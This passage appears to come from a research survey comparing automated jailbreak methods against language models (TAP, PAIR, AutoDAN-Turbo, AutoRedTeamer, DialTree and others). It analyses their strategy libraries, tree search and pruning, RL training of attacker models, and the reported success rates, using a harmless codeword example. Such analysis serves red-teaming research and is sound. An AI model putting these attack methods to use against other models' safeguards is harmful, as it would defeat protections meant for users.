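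By October 2025, attackers could download a ready-made library of strategies. *AutoDAN-Reasoning* (Liu and Xiao, 2025) used it with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, which succeeded on 67.8% of HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, 68.9% against Llama-3.1-70B and 21.2% against o4-mini. When the attacker wrote eight prompts from the same retrieved strategies and kept the best, the rates rose to 79.4%, 82.0% and 26.1%. The original procedure writes one prompt per retrieval, so it doesn't make full use of the library, but writing eight requires eight times as many queries in each round.

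Some later tests make little use of the library. *AutoRISE* (2026) tested AutoDAN-Turbo with its released library but allowed two rounds per goal instead of 150, to keep costs close to those of the other attacks it compared. Only the second round can draw on the library, so a low score under this limit may mean only that AutoDAN-Turbo had one chance to use it.

### AutoRedTeamer's memory

AutoRedTeamer stores its experience as records of which attacks work. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRedTeamer*, give one agent the job of reading recent research papers and writing code for the attacks they describe. A second agent chooses among these attacks and can apply several in sequence to the same test case. Its memory has three parts:

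- a long-term record of earlier test cases and the attacks chosen for them
- running statistics for each attack, including its success rate, its cost in queries and how often the agent has used it
- a short-term record of the attacks already applied to the current test case

For a new test case, AutoRedTeamer looks up similar earlier cases and what worked on them. AutoDAN-Turbo searches by the target's reply instead, so if a target refuses everything in the same words, every refusal would retrieve the same strategies, whatever the goal. AutoRedTeamer's lookup would still distinguish between goals.

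With GPT-4o as the target, Zhou and colleagues compared the full system with one that did not use its memory and one that chose attacks at random. This test is missing for AutoDAN-Turbo.

| Version | ASR | Queries per test case |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoRedTeamer | 69% | 16 |
| Without memory | 43% | 24 |
| Random choice of attacks | 12% | 20 |

Memory raised the success rate by 26 points and reduced the number of queries by a third. This is better evidence that stored experience helps than the AutoDAN-Turbo paper offers, but it covers only one target and doesn't show which part of the memory was responsible. The short-term record works much like PAIR's history and disappears when the test case ends, so some of the 26 points may not come from what the system learned on earlier goals. The version without memory still did far better than random choice, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to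 the language model's existing knowledge and reasoning.

The memory may be most useful for finding a good combination of attacks. When Zhou and colleagues used only the best pair of attacks from the memory on every goal, it succeeded on 83% with Llama-3.1-70B, about the same as the 82% for the whole adaptive system.

They also compared AutoRedTeamer with AutoDAN-Turbo. AutoRedTeamer's success rate was much higher on Claude-3.5-Sonnet (28% against 2%) but lower on GPT-4o (69% against 76%), although they claim in a table caption that it was higher on all models. By their count, AutoDAN-Turbo needed about 60,000 queries in advance and AutoRedTeamer needed 82. AutoRedTeamer needed so few because it started with four human-designed attacks and takes others from published research. The count leaves out the work of inventing those attacks.

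Their paper says that AutoDAN-Turbo has no "attack memory", meaning a running record of how often each strategy or combination succeeds. By that definition the claim is correct, because AutoDAN-Turbo records the rise in score that led to a strategy's discovery but doesn't revise that number when the strategy later fails.

### Context, library and weights compared

An attacker can keep experience in its current context (as PAIR does), in a stored library, or in its weights (as MTSA and Jailbreak-R1 do).

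| | Context | Library | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What persists across goals | Nothing | Strategies, examples and statistics | Changed habits in writing prompts |
| What a person can read | The whole record | Every entry | Only the prompts that the model writes |
| Cost of an update | A longer input at each later step | A few model calls per entry | A training run |
| How it goes stale | Old failures can mislead the attacker until the attempt ends | Entries describe targets that have since changed | Habits suit the targets used in training |

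Building AutoDAN-Turbo's whole strategy library took about 60,000 queries, more than each of Tava's reinforcement-learning runs. Adding one strategy takes only one call to the summariser and one to the embedding model, and a person can also add one by typing it in. A library therefore saves effort mainly for people who download it or extend it a little.

Readability matters for safety testing because a developer has to know what to fix. A library entry names the weakness and includes an example, which is more useful than a set of weights as long as the developer remembers that the description is the summariser's interpretation and may be wrong.

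A library's entries can be removed or marked down one at a time, which is hard to do with habits in weights. *DACE* shows one way to do it. In this system, by Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), an attacker and a defending model train against each other, and an archive stores the successful attacks for the defender to practise on. Each attack has a count of successes s and failures f, from which the system estimates the chance that it still works:

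p = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

At the start of every round, the counts of successes and failures both shrink by a fixed factor, 0.9 by default. An attack with eight successes and two failures starts with an estimate of 0.75. If nobody tries it again, the estimate falls to 0.69 after ten rounds and 0.61 after twenty, moving towards 0.5, which means no information. The system deletes an attack only when its estimate is below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than two, so one chance refusal isn't enough to remove it. AutoDAN-Turbo doesn't discount old results, so a rise in score measured against a 2024 model keeps its full weight in a test of a 2026 model.

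A model can also lose old knowledge when further training changes its weights. Yu and colleagues describe defenders that become vulnerable again to attacks they had learned to resist, because training moved on to other attacks. An attacker that keeps training could presumably lose old strategies in the same way. Adding new entries to a library doesn't remove the old ones, though the old ones may become harder to retrieve.

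### Whether "trained" is one property or two

The training column combines whether preparation changed the attacker's weights and whether the attack keeps text or records from earlier goals and uses them on new ones. AutoDAN-Turbo does not change the weights, but it does reuse stored material. To test for such reuse, one can delete everything the attack has stored, leave the weights alone and see whether its prompts for a new goal change.

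| | No stored experience | Stored experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights unchanged** | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo, AutoRedTeamer, GCG with a shared string |
| **Weights trained** | MTSA, Jailbreak-R1 | None of the six |

GCG's shared string counts as stored experience because the attack reuses it on new goals. The DACE attacker nearly fills the empty cell because its weights change and it has an archive. However, the archive affects the attacker's rewards during training and is not part of its input when it writes a prompt.

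A table would describe these attacks better with two columns, one for whether the attacker's weights were trained and one for whether it had learned from earlier attempts. With only the first column, AutoDAN-Turbo's advantage over PAIR looks like a gain from a better untrained method, even though AutoDAN-Turbo has also had tens of thousands of queries of practice. A fair comparison would report the size of AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library, which goals and targets went into it, and whether it was still growing during the test.

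## Whether the attack searches a tree

An attack searches a tree if it generates several continuations from the same point in an attempt and then uses a rule to select which ones to extend. One can test for this by checking whether the attack selects among prompts that share the same earlier exchanges when it chooses what to keep for the next step.

The branching factor, b, is the number of continuations the attacker writes from each point in the tree. The depth, d, is the maximum number of steps in an attempt. The width, w, is the maximum number of alternatives the attack keeps from one step to the next. Pruning means deleting branches, either because they look unpromising or because there are more than w of them. Some limit is necessary because the tree grows exponentially. With b = 4 and no pruning, the tenth step alone would have over a million prompts.

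PAIR retries in parallel streams that never split and are never ranked against one another, so it does not search a tree. GCG is closer to a tree search because it branches at every step, but it keeps only one candidate each time.

| Method | Branching | Width | Depth | What decides which branches continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 1 | 30 separate streams | 3 | Nothing; streams never compete |
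| GCG | 512 | 1 | 500 | The lowest loss |
| TAP | 4 | 10 | 10 | An off-topic check, then the judge's score |
| DialTree in training | 4 | 32 | 5 | Format and topic checks, then chance |
| DialTree in the reported attacks | 1 | 1 | 5 | Nothing; there is one conversation |

### One level of TAP

Mehrotra and colleagues presented TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. Each leaf, the current end of a branch, holds a prompt and the history that led to it. TAP repeats four steps until it finds a jailbreak or reaches its maximum depth.

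1. **Branch.** For each leaf, the attacker reads that leaf's history and writes b new prompts.
2. **Prune by topic.** An evaluator model checks whether each new prompt still asks for the same information as the goal. TAP deletes those that don't, before they reach the target.
3. **Query and score.** The target answers each remaining prompt without any memory of the others. The evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10, and a 10 ends the run as a success. Otherwise the prompt, reply and score go into that leaf's history.
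4. **Prune by score.** If more than w leaves remain, TAP keeps the w with the highest scores.

In the codeword example, suppose b and w are both 2 and two leaves remain. Leaf A's history includes a reply revealing that the codeword is a fruit, while leaf B's history contains only a refusal. The scores are invented.

| Leaf | New prompt | Off-topic? | Reply | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
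| A | Asks which fruit the instructions name | No | "A yellow one that people cook" | 6 | Yes |
| A | Asks for a recipe for fruit jam | Yes | None; TAP doesn't send the prompt | None | No |
| B | Asks for the codeword or, failing that, its length | No | "It has six letters" | 4 | Yes |
| B | Asks for the codeword again, more politely | No | A refusal | 1 | No |

The history of one surviving leaf shows that the codeword is a yellow fruit, and the history of the other shows that it has six letters. The attacker reads only one leaf's history at a time, so it never sees both facts together. An attacker that read both histories together could probably guess "quince" at once. Mehrotra and colleagues keep the histories separate so that the attacker can try different strategies in different branches.

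TAP becomes PAIR if the branching factor b is 1 and both kinds of pruning are off. Each leaf then has one successor, so the tree is a single chain that follows PAIR's loop. If pruning were left on, only the off-topic check would distinguish the two methods, because a single leaf never exceeds the width and so is never pruned by score.

### Why a tree might beat separate chains

Mehrotra and colleagues found two weaknesses in PAIR that the tree should correct. One is that many of the opening prompts in PAIR's parallel streams followed nearly identical strategies. They suspect the cause is that every stream starts with the same empty history, and an attacker given the same input repeatedly tends to produce similar prompts. TAP generates only four prompts from the empty history, and all later prompts start from histories that already differ.

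The other weakness is that many of PAIR's prompts drift off topic. When an off-topic prompt stayed in the history, the next prompt was much more likely to be off topic too, with a probability of up to 50%. Deleting an off-topic prompt therefore saves a query and keeps the error out of later prompts.

Pruning can also permanently lose branches that would have led to a jailbreak, because TAP never returns to a branch it has deleted. A branch that ended in a refusal with a score of 1 might have succeeded after one more rewording, and the judge's scores identify such branches only imperfectly.

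### TAP's original results

Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two attacks on 50 goals from AdvBench. Both used Vicuna-13B as the attacker and GPT-4 as the evaluator. The query counts are averages over all goals, including those on which the attack failed.

| Target | PAIR, ASR | PAIR, queries | TAP, ASR | TAP, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 14.7 | 98% | 11.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60.0 | 4% | 66.4 |
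| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56% | 37.7 | 76% | 23.1 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 39.6 | 90% | 28.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 44% | 47.1 | 84% | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40.3 | 94% | 16.2 |
| PaLM-2 | 86% | 27.6 | 98% | 16.2 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81% | 11.3 | 96% | 12.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55.0 | 60% | 116.2 |

TAP succeeded more often than PAIR on all nine targets, and on six of them it also needed fewer queries. PAIR ran here as a set of short parallel streams, so the results for those six targets are evidence that tree search works better than simple retries.

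The comparison is less even on the hardest targets. PAIR never succeeded on Llama-2 and averaged exactly 60 queries, which suggests that 60 was its limit. TAP could send up to 340, with 4 at the first level of its tree, 16 at the second and 40 at each of the other eight. The paper gives a simpler bound of b × w × d, which is 400. On Claude 3 Opus, PAIR used close to 60 queries and TAP used more than twice as many, so some of TAP's 36-point lead may come from the extra queries.

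GPT-4 also guided both attacks and judged whether they had succeeded. Mehrotra and colleagues estimate that it wrongly counted 13% of failures as jailbreaks, so they labelled the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. TAP's lead on GPT-4-Turbo was 18% by their labels, compared with 40 points by GPT-4's. Much of the 40-point lead seems to have come from replies that GPT-4 labelled as jailbreaks and the human readers did not.

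Another experiment suggests how much these scores vary. The researchers added Llama Guard to each target and replaced any reply it classified as unsafe with a refusal. On GPT-4-Turbo, PAIR's success rate fell from 44% to 22%, while TAP's fell only from 84% to 80%. On Claude 3 Opus, however, PAIR's rate rose from 24% to 48%, above TAP's 44%. A filter that only blocks replies shouldn't help an attacker, so the 24-point rise, measured on 50 goals, probably reflects chance or a change in the model between tests.

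Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP's prompts transferred to other models about as often as PAIR's, though which attack did better depended on the pair of models. Of the 42 TAP prompts that jailbroke GPT-4-Turbo, 24 also worked on GPT-4, compared with 18 of PAIR's 22. Of the 49 TAP prompts that jailbroke Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, compared with 10 of PAIR's 47.

### What branching and pruning each contribute

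To separate the two parts of TAP, Mehrotra and colleagues removed them one at a time, with GPT-4-Turbo as the target.

| Version | ASR | Queries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Branching without the off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| The off-topic check without branching | 48% | 33.1 |
| PAIR | 44% | 47.1 |

Without the off-topic check, TAP used more than twice as many queries and still succeeded less often. This is because TAP keeps only ten leaves, and if off-topic prompts fill those places, it may delete every on-topic prompt. The version without the check still pruned by score, so no experiment tests branching without any pruning.

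The version without branching had a success rate 36 points lower, but this may be weaker evidence for the tree than it appears, because the single chains seem to have been very short. A single chain sends far fewer queries than a tree, so the researchers ran it up to 40 times per goal and counted a success if any run succeeded. This version failed on 26 of the 50 goals (52%), each after 40 runs, for a total of 1,040 failed runs. The 50 goals together used only about 1,655 queries. Even if all of those went to failed goals, a failed run averaged fewer than two queries, although the depth limit allowed ten.

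The likely reason is that a chain with one branch ends as soon as the evaluator judges its only prompt to be off topic, while in the full tree three siblings may survive the same check. Branching therefore partly serves to let the search continue after pruning, and the 36-point drop doesn't isolate the benefit of exploring alternatives. The comparison between PAIR and the version without the off-topic check is a better measure of that benefit, showing a gain of 28 points from branching and selection by score, for 8 more queries per goal.

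### TAP and PAIR in later tests

The most recent comparison of TAP and PAIR comes from the 2026 DACE experiments, which measured how well safety training protects models against attacks it didn't include. Yu and colleagues report results on 320 HarmBench goals from OpenRT, a testing framework in which both attacks use the same attacker model and judge. They suggest interpreting the difference between the two attacks' results as the benefit of searching a tree over rewriting a prompt in a single sequence. The table gives success rates in percent for the original models and for versions hardened by DACE and by MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender against each other.

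| Target | Version | PAIR | TAP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 44.4 | 63.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MAGIC | 25.3 | 35.6 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DACE | 17.8 | 33.4 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Original | 31.9 | 49.7 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MAGIC | 21.9 | 30.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DACE | 12.5 | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 37.2 | 45.9 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MAGIC | 20.9 | 24.7 | 3.8 |
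| Llama-3.1-8B | DACE | 7.2 | 10.0 | 2.8 |

TAP also beat PAIR against the three other defences in the paper, so it led in all 17 combinations of model and defence. Each figure comes from one run, so this consistency is more persuasive than the gap in any single combination.

PAIR and TAP shared an attacker and a judge, but each ran with its own default query budget. PAIR's default in OpenRT is up to 20 rounds of refinement per goal, and the paper doesn't state TAP's. If TAP sent several times as many queries, the extra queries would explain some of its lead. Some of the gap may also come from running PAIR as one long stream, since its developers recommended many short ones.

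Yu and colleagues took all the results except those for DACE from the MAGIC paper. To check that this was fair, they retrained MAGIC, and its scores on their main safety benchmarks differed from the published ones by at most 0.75 points. They didn't check TAP or PAIR this way. All three targets are small open models from 2024, so the results, though recent, don't show how the attacks perform on current commercial models.

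Guo and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the 2025 DialTree tests. The next table compares plain averages over the targets in each test, leaving out models with added defences.

| Test | Targets | PAIR | TAP | Gap in points | TAP's rate divided by PAIR's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrotra and colleagues | 9 | 58.1% | 77.8% | 19.7 | 1.34 |
| Guo and colleagues (DialTree) | 12 | 17.6% | 22.4% | 4.8 | 1.27 |
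| Yu and colleagues | 3 | 37.8% | 53.1% | 15.3 | 1.40 |

TAP's lead over PAIR varies fourfold in percentage points, but on average TAP succeeded on about 1.3 to 1.4 times as many goals, whether the test was easy or hard. The tree search seems to multiply the underlying attacker's success rate, so it adds little when that rate is low.

The ratio doesn't hold for every target. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both of the later tests included, PAIR led TAP by 33.5% to 29.5% in the DialTree tests but trailed it by 37.2% to 45.9% in the OpenRT figures. On a single model, the choice of judge, attacker and budget can evidently outweigh the effect of the tree.

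### How DialTree's conversations branch

DialTree's tree is made of conversations with a target that keeps earlier turns in its context. Each node is the dialogue so far, and its branches are different ways to continue it. Training follows the same procedure at every turn.

1. For each active conversation, the attacker writes four continuations. Each consists of private reasoning and a question.
2. The target answers each question with that branch's earlier questions and replies in its input. The four branches share a past, but the target never receives one branch's new question along with another's.
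3. A safety classifier scores each reply from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.5, the branch counts as a success and stops growing.
4. Three rules prune the other branches. DialTree deletes a branch if the attacker left out the reasoning or the question, or if the question has drifted away from the goal. If more than 32 branches are left, it keeps 32 at random.

DialTree removes faulty branches and then chooses at random among the rest, whereas TAP keeps the branches with the highest scores. Random choice suits DialTree because it is used for training, which needs examples of failure as well as success, and because a mild early question may score badly even though it prepares for a later success.

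The topic checks differ for a similar reason. TAP deletes any prompt that doesn't ask for the goal itself, which makes sense when every prompt starts a new conversation. DialTree deletes a question if a classifier estimates a chance above 10% that the question contradicts the goal. The classifier estimates whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it.

In the codeword example, a question about what the target likes to cook neither follows from the goal nor contradicts it. DialTree would keep that question, but TAP would delete it.

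### From paths to a GRPO group

When the tree is complete, Guo and colleagues collect every path from the root to a surviving leaf, each of which is a full conversation. A path earns a reward of 1 if any reply along it counted as a success and 0 otherwise. Up to 32 paths for the same goal then form one group for GRPO, which compares each path's reward with the group's average.

The tree helps because some of these paths share an opening. For example, a small tree for the codeword goal might have two first questions, each with two continuations.

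| Path | First question | Second question | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What do you like to cook? | Which fruit do you use most? | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | What do you like to cook? | What do you like to drink? | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | What is the first letter? | What is the second letter? | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | What is the first letter? | How many letters are there? | 0 | −0.58 |

Paths 1 and 2 are identical up to the second question, so only that question, or chance in the replies, can explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The advantages of the cooking question, which appears in both paths, add up to about +1.2, while the question about the first letter gets about −1.2. GRPO therefore makes the cooking question more likely even though one of its continuations failed. With four separate conversations, each path would probably have its own opening, and we couldn't tell which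 of its two questions had affected the outcome.

The tree also skews the training group toward failed conversations. A success in the first turn ends its branch and adds only one path to the group, while a failed question keeps branching and can add many. Even an attacker that often succeeds early will therefore train on groups with many failed conversations.

### Why training must protect the format

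The attacker's output must contain fixed markers that show where the reasoning and the question begin. SFT trains the attacker to write them, but during reinforcement learning it increasingly left them out, and the share of invalid outputs rose from almost zero to over 70%.

Guo and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO assigns advantages. It applies a failed path's negative advantage to every token in the path, including the markers, even though they didn't cause the failure. About 60% of paths have a negative advantage early in training, so training mostly pushes the markers' probability down. Pruning alone doesn't correct this, because malformed branches never enter the group and so receive no penalty, while well-formed branches that fail are penalized.

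The remedy is a mask that leaves the markers out of the update when a path has a negative advantage:

M = 0 if the token is a format marker and A < 0; otherwise M = 1

Each token's term in the GRPO objective is multiplied by M. In successful paths the markers still become more likely, along with everything else.

Guo and colleagues compared the selective mask with two simpler choices. Without a mask, nearly all conversations contained a malformed turn within 40 training steps, and the reward fell almost to zero. Masking the markers in every path only delayed this, with nearly all conversations malformed after 60 steps. With the selective mask, the share of malformed conversations stayed below 50% for most of training. The constant mask's failure suggests that the attacker needs regular reinforcement of the format to keep it, because updates to other tokens change the same weights.

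### The size of DialTree's tree

With a branching factor of 4, a width of 32 and a depth of 5, the number of queries depends on whether DialTree prunes before or after the target replies. The paper's main text puts pruning after the reply, but its outline of the algorithm puts the format and topic checks before it. The table shows the most queries one tree could send if the width limit applies before the reply and if it applies after, assuming no branch fails a check or jailbreaks the target.

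| Turn | Active conversations | Questions written | Queries, limit applied first | Queries, limit applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 | 16 | 64 | 32 | 64 |
| 4 | 32 | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 32 | 128 |
| Total | | 340 | 116 | 340 |

For comparison, 32 separate conversations of five turns each would take 160 queries. A tree that prunes before querying takes fewer because its paths share their early turns. A tree that queries before pruning can take more than twice as many, since it queries branches that it then discards.

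The attacker's conversations were more varied with branching than without it, even though branches share their early turns. Guo and colleagues measured this with Self-BLEU, which is higher when texts in a set share more wording. Over the first 100 training steps, it averaged 0.554 with no branching, 0.221 with two branches and 0.160 with four. With eight branches it rose to 0.269, because the attacker began to write near duplicates. One possible reason for the high value without branching is that the attacker settled on a few openings sooner, but the experiment doesn't test this.

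### Search in training and search during an attack

The DialTree table lists both TAP and DialTree as using search, but they search at different stages. TAP grows a new tree for each goal while attacking the target under test, whereas DialTree grows trees only during training, against Llama-3.2-1B. DialTree's reported attacks run without the tree, so the search affects them only through the attacker's weights.

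TAP can spend hundreds of queries on a single goal, which the target's provider might notice or block. DialTree's trees send their queries to a small model that the developers run themselves. But TAP adapts its search to each target, while DialTree depends on its training carrying over to new targets.

The table gives MTSA a "no", but it arguably should be a "yes" if search during training counts. Like DialTree, MTSA learns by comparing prompts written at the same point in a conversation, though it doesn't grow a full tree. Separate columns for search during the attack and search during training would distinguish TAP from DialTree and show that MTSA resembles DialTree.

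No experiment in the DialTree paper uses tree search during an attack, so its value there is unknown. It could have added little on four of the targets, where retries alone raised the success rate from 85.1% of goals with one attempt to 98.6% with three and 99.5% with five.

### What the tree adds to DialTree

DialTree's high success rates come from several sources. The breakdown below averages results over the ten targets that appear in all of the relevant experiments.

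| Version of the attacker | Average ASR | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.9% | |
| SFT and GRPO, no tree | 68.8% | 24.9 |
| SFT and GRPO, tree with two branches | 77.3% | 8.5 |
| Full method, four branches and more training goals | 85.3% | 8.0 |

Reinforcement learning without a tree produces the largest gain, about three times the gain from adding the tree. The last step, to the full method, adds branches and also raises the number of training goals from 200 to 500. More goals didn't help when Guo and colleagues varied only their number, so the extra branches may account for most of the last step's gain.

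The gain in success from the two-branch tree ranges from zero on Gemini-2.0-Flash to 16.5 points on Grok-4. On Mistral-7B, the only target for which the paper gives figures on group size, raising the number of conversations in a group from 8 to 32 increased success by 15 points, compared with 5.5 points from the tree.

Pruning is essential to the tree. On three open targets (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B), the averages were as follows.

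| | With format and topic pruning | Without either |
|---|---|---|
| **Tree** | 76.2% | 51.2% |
| **No tree** | 66.3% | Not tested |

Tree search without pruning scored 15 points lower than pruning alone. It also fell slightly below the attacker trained only with SFT, which averaged 53.2% on these targets, so reinforcement learning with an unpruned tree brought no improvement. Dropping only the format check gave 65.5% and dropping only the topic check gave 69.3%, so either omission cancelled most or all of the tree's advantage.

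The empty cell, training with neither a tree nor pruning, limits what we can conclude from these numbers. If that training also collapsed, pruning would be necessary for this kind of reinforcement learning with or without a tree. If it didn't, the tree would be causing the collapse that pruning prevents. The second possibility is plausible, because a bad early turn in a tree spoils every path that branches from it.

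### The tree's gain and the variation between training runs

Training involves chance, so two attackers trained in the same way can differ. Guo and colleagues repeated DialTree's training five times with different random seeds. The table shows the mean and standard deviation for the closed models next to the scores in the paper's main results.

| Target | Main result | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation |
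|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85.8% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90% | 93.8% | 3.0 |
| o3-mini | 86.5% | 87.8% | 8.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 87.5% | 89.9% | 3.4 |
| Grok-4 | 75% | 90.4% | 10.8 |

They conclude that the training is reproducible. That is fair for the claim that DialTree beats the other attacks, since it leads most of them by far more than these deviations. It is less clear for the tree's contribution, which is about as large as the deviations.

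The problem is clearest on Grok-4. The full method scored 75% in the main results, but the reduced version, with half the branches and fewer goals, scored 89.5%, and GRPO without a tree scored 73%. The tree therefore adds either 2 points or more than 16 on this target, depending on the run. The mean of 90.4% suggests that the main result was an unlucky run.

On these five models, the tree raised the average from 68.7% to 77.3%, a gain of 8.6 points, but the comparison used only one training run for each version. A rough estimate of chance variation assumes that both versions vary as much as the five repeated runs did. If a good run is equally good on every target, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 8.9 points, and the gain is no larger than ordinary chance variation. If results on different targets vary independently, the standard deviation is about 4.4 points,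 and the gain is about twice that. The true standard deviation is probably between these two values, because each run produces one attacker that is tested on all the targets.

The tree version did at least as well on all ten targets, but for the same reason these aren't ten separate confirmations. The tests of training-set size give another reason for caution. With two branches, success on GPT-4o was 54.5% with 100 training goals, 77.5% with 200, 51% with 500 and 59.5% with 1,200. Guo and colleagues suggest that too many goals add noise to training, but chance differences between single runs could produce much of this pattern. The experiment that measured the tree's gain used 200 goals, the setting where the tree version happened to do best.

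## How far published success rates can be compared

In one published test, Guo and colleagues ran all six attacks side by side for the DialTree paper, along with three other multi-turn attacks, including their own. They used 200 HarmBench goals and twelve target models from 2025 or earlier, and gave each attack one attempt per goal. The next table gives each attack's unweighted average success rate over the twelve targets. It also counts the columns in the DialTree paper's comparison table where the attack has an entry other than "no" or "none".

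| Attack | Columns with an entry | Average ASR | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0 | 12.4% | 0% (three targets) | 43% (Mistral-7B) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 1 | 15.2% | 1.5% (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 34.5% (Mistral-7B) |
| PAIR | 1 | 17.6% | 2.5% (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 41.5% (Mistral-7B) |
| ActorAttack | 2 | 22.1% | 4.5% (Grok-4) | 35% (GPT-4.1-mini) |
| TAP | 2 | 22.4% | 3.5% (GPT-oss-20B) | 48.5% (Mistral-7B) |
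| MTSA | 3 | 31.5% | 0.5% (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 53% (Mistral-7B) |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 1 | 33.6% | 8% (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 54.5% (o3-mini) |
| X-Teaming | 2 | 37.2% | 9.5% (Claude-4-Sonnet) | 67% (Mistral-7B) |
| DialTree | 4 | 81.4% | 53.5% (GPT-oss-20B) | 90% (GPT-4.1-mini) |

DialTree beat every rival on every target by at least 18 points. Its developers ran all the rivals themselves, so a rival's low score could partly reflect how they set it up.

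Attacks with more entries tended to score higher, but the count doesn't predict the order of the attacks that scored between GCG and DialTree. AutoDAN-Turbo has one entry and beat MTSA, which has three. Jailbreak-R1 did worse than PAIR despite having a trained attacker, which PAIR lacks. PAIR's lead is small, but it was ahead on ten of the twelve targets. AutoDAN-Turbo's lead over MTSA depends on a single target, o3-mini, without which MTSA would be ahead by 32.8% to 31.7%.

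Comparing attacks that differ in only one column doesn't give a stable value for any of the properties either.

| Column that differs | Change in average ASR, in points |
|---|---|
| Attacker's history | GCG to PAIR +5.2; GCG to AutoDAN-Turbo +21.2 |
| Target's history | PAIR to X-Teaming +19.6; PAIR to ActorAttack +4.5; AutoDAN-Turbo to X-Teaming +3.6; AutoDAN-Turbo to ActorAttack −11.5 |
| Training | ActorAttack to MTSA +9.4; GCG to Jailbreak-R1 +2.8; X-Teaming to MTSA −5.7 |
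| Search | PAIR to TAP +4.8; AutoDAN-Turbo to TAP −11.2 |
| None | PAIR to AutoDAN-Turbo +16.0; ActorAttack to X-Teaming +15.1 |

The last row covers two pairs of attacks. The attacks in each pair have identical entries in all four columns, but their scores differ by 15 or 16 points. Unrecorded factors therefore matter at least as much as most of the recorded differences.

### One attack, four scores on GPT-4o

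Scores from different papers vary even more. The next table lists results, in percent, on GPT-4o from four papers that each introduced one of the attacks.

| | DialTree paper | Jailbreak-R1 paper | MTSA paper | TAP paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 200 from HarmBench | HarmBench | 200 from AdvBench | 50 from AdvBench |
| Judge | GPT-4o, top score only | HarmBench's classifier | GPT-4o | GPT-4, top score only |
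| GCG | 12.5 | n/a | 12.5 | n/a |
| PAIR | 18 | 35 | 61 | 78 |
| TAP | 20 | 37.5 | n/a | 94 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40.5 | 49 | n/a | n/a |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 27 | 62 | n/a | n/a |
| ActorAttack | 25.5 | n/a | 51.5 | n/a |
| MTSA | 43.5 | n/a | 66.5 | n/a |

PAIR's success rate ranges from 18% to 78%, so a reader can conclude almost nothing from the claim that an attack "succeeds on 60% of goals with GPT-4o" alone. Chance explains little of this range. With 200 goals and a success rate near 20%, sampling error is about 5.5 points either way, which could explain the difference between PAIR's 18% and TAP's 20% but not the difference between 18% and 61%. GCG's identical scores in two papers may be a coincidence, since the papers used different goals.

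In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers across papers when differences in protocol changed what the numbers measured. That rule is sensible here because these papers differ in several ways at once, and nobody has varied those factors one at a time. Some explanations can still be checked against the scores.

The number of attempts could account for the drop in Jailbreak-R1's success rate on GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues' Jailbreak-R1 paper allowed up to five attempts per goal. If each attempt succeeded 27% of the time and all goals were equally hard, at least one of five attempts would succeed on 79% of goals, so a rate of 62% is quite possible.

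On Gemini-2.0-Flash, Jailbreak-R1 scored 47% in its own paper and 5% in the DialTree tests. The number of attempts can't explain this gap, because five attempts that each succeed on 5% of the goals can cover at most 25% of them. A stricter judge in the DialTree tests doesn't easily explain it either. It should have lowered the other attacks' scores too, but TAP rose from 26% to 31% and AutoDAN-Turbo from 31.5% to 38.5%. The two groups probably ran Jailbreak-R1 differently.

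Attacks don't consistently show larger leads in their developers' own tests than in other groups' tests, even though researchers have an interest in their rivals scoring poorly. Jailbreak-R1 led PAIR by 27 points in its own paper and by 9 in the DialTree tests, which is consistent with favouritism. But MTSA led PAIR by only 5.5 points when Guo and colleagues tested their own attack, and by 25.5 points in the DialTree tests. The DialTree and Jailbreak-R1 papers rank PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN-Turbo, which neither group developed, in the same order.

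The test goals may also overlap with those used to develop an attack. Guo and colleagues trained DialTree on goals separate from the test goals. Some of Jailbreak-R1's training goals came from HarmBench, and AutoDAN-Turbo's original library grew as it ran on the HarmBench goals, so both may have an advantage on that benchmark over attacks developed without it.

The tables in these papers list the target as GPT-4o without a dated version. A provider can change a model or its filters without changing the name, so two groups testing "GPT-4o" months apart may have tested different systems.

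### Where judges draw the line

The DialTree tests scored replies on a five-point scale. A 1 meant a refusal, a 2 meant a warning or general information, and a 3 meant the reply engaged with the request without containing anything glaringly inappropriate. A 4 meant the reply contained prohibited content but fell short of what the user wanted. A 5 meant full compliance, and only a 5 counted as a success.

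In the codeword example, suppose the replies to four attempts are a refusal, an explanation of what codewords are for, a hint that the codeword is a fruit, and the codeword itself, "quince". The success rate for these replies is 25% if the judge counts only the codeword as a success, and 50% if it also counts a useful hint.

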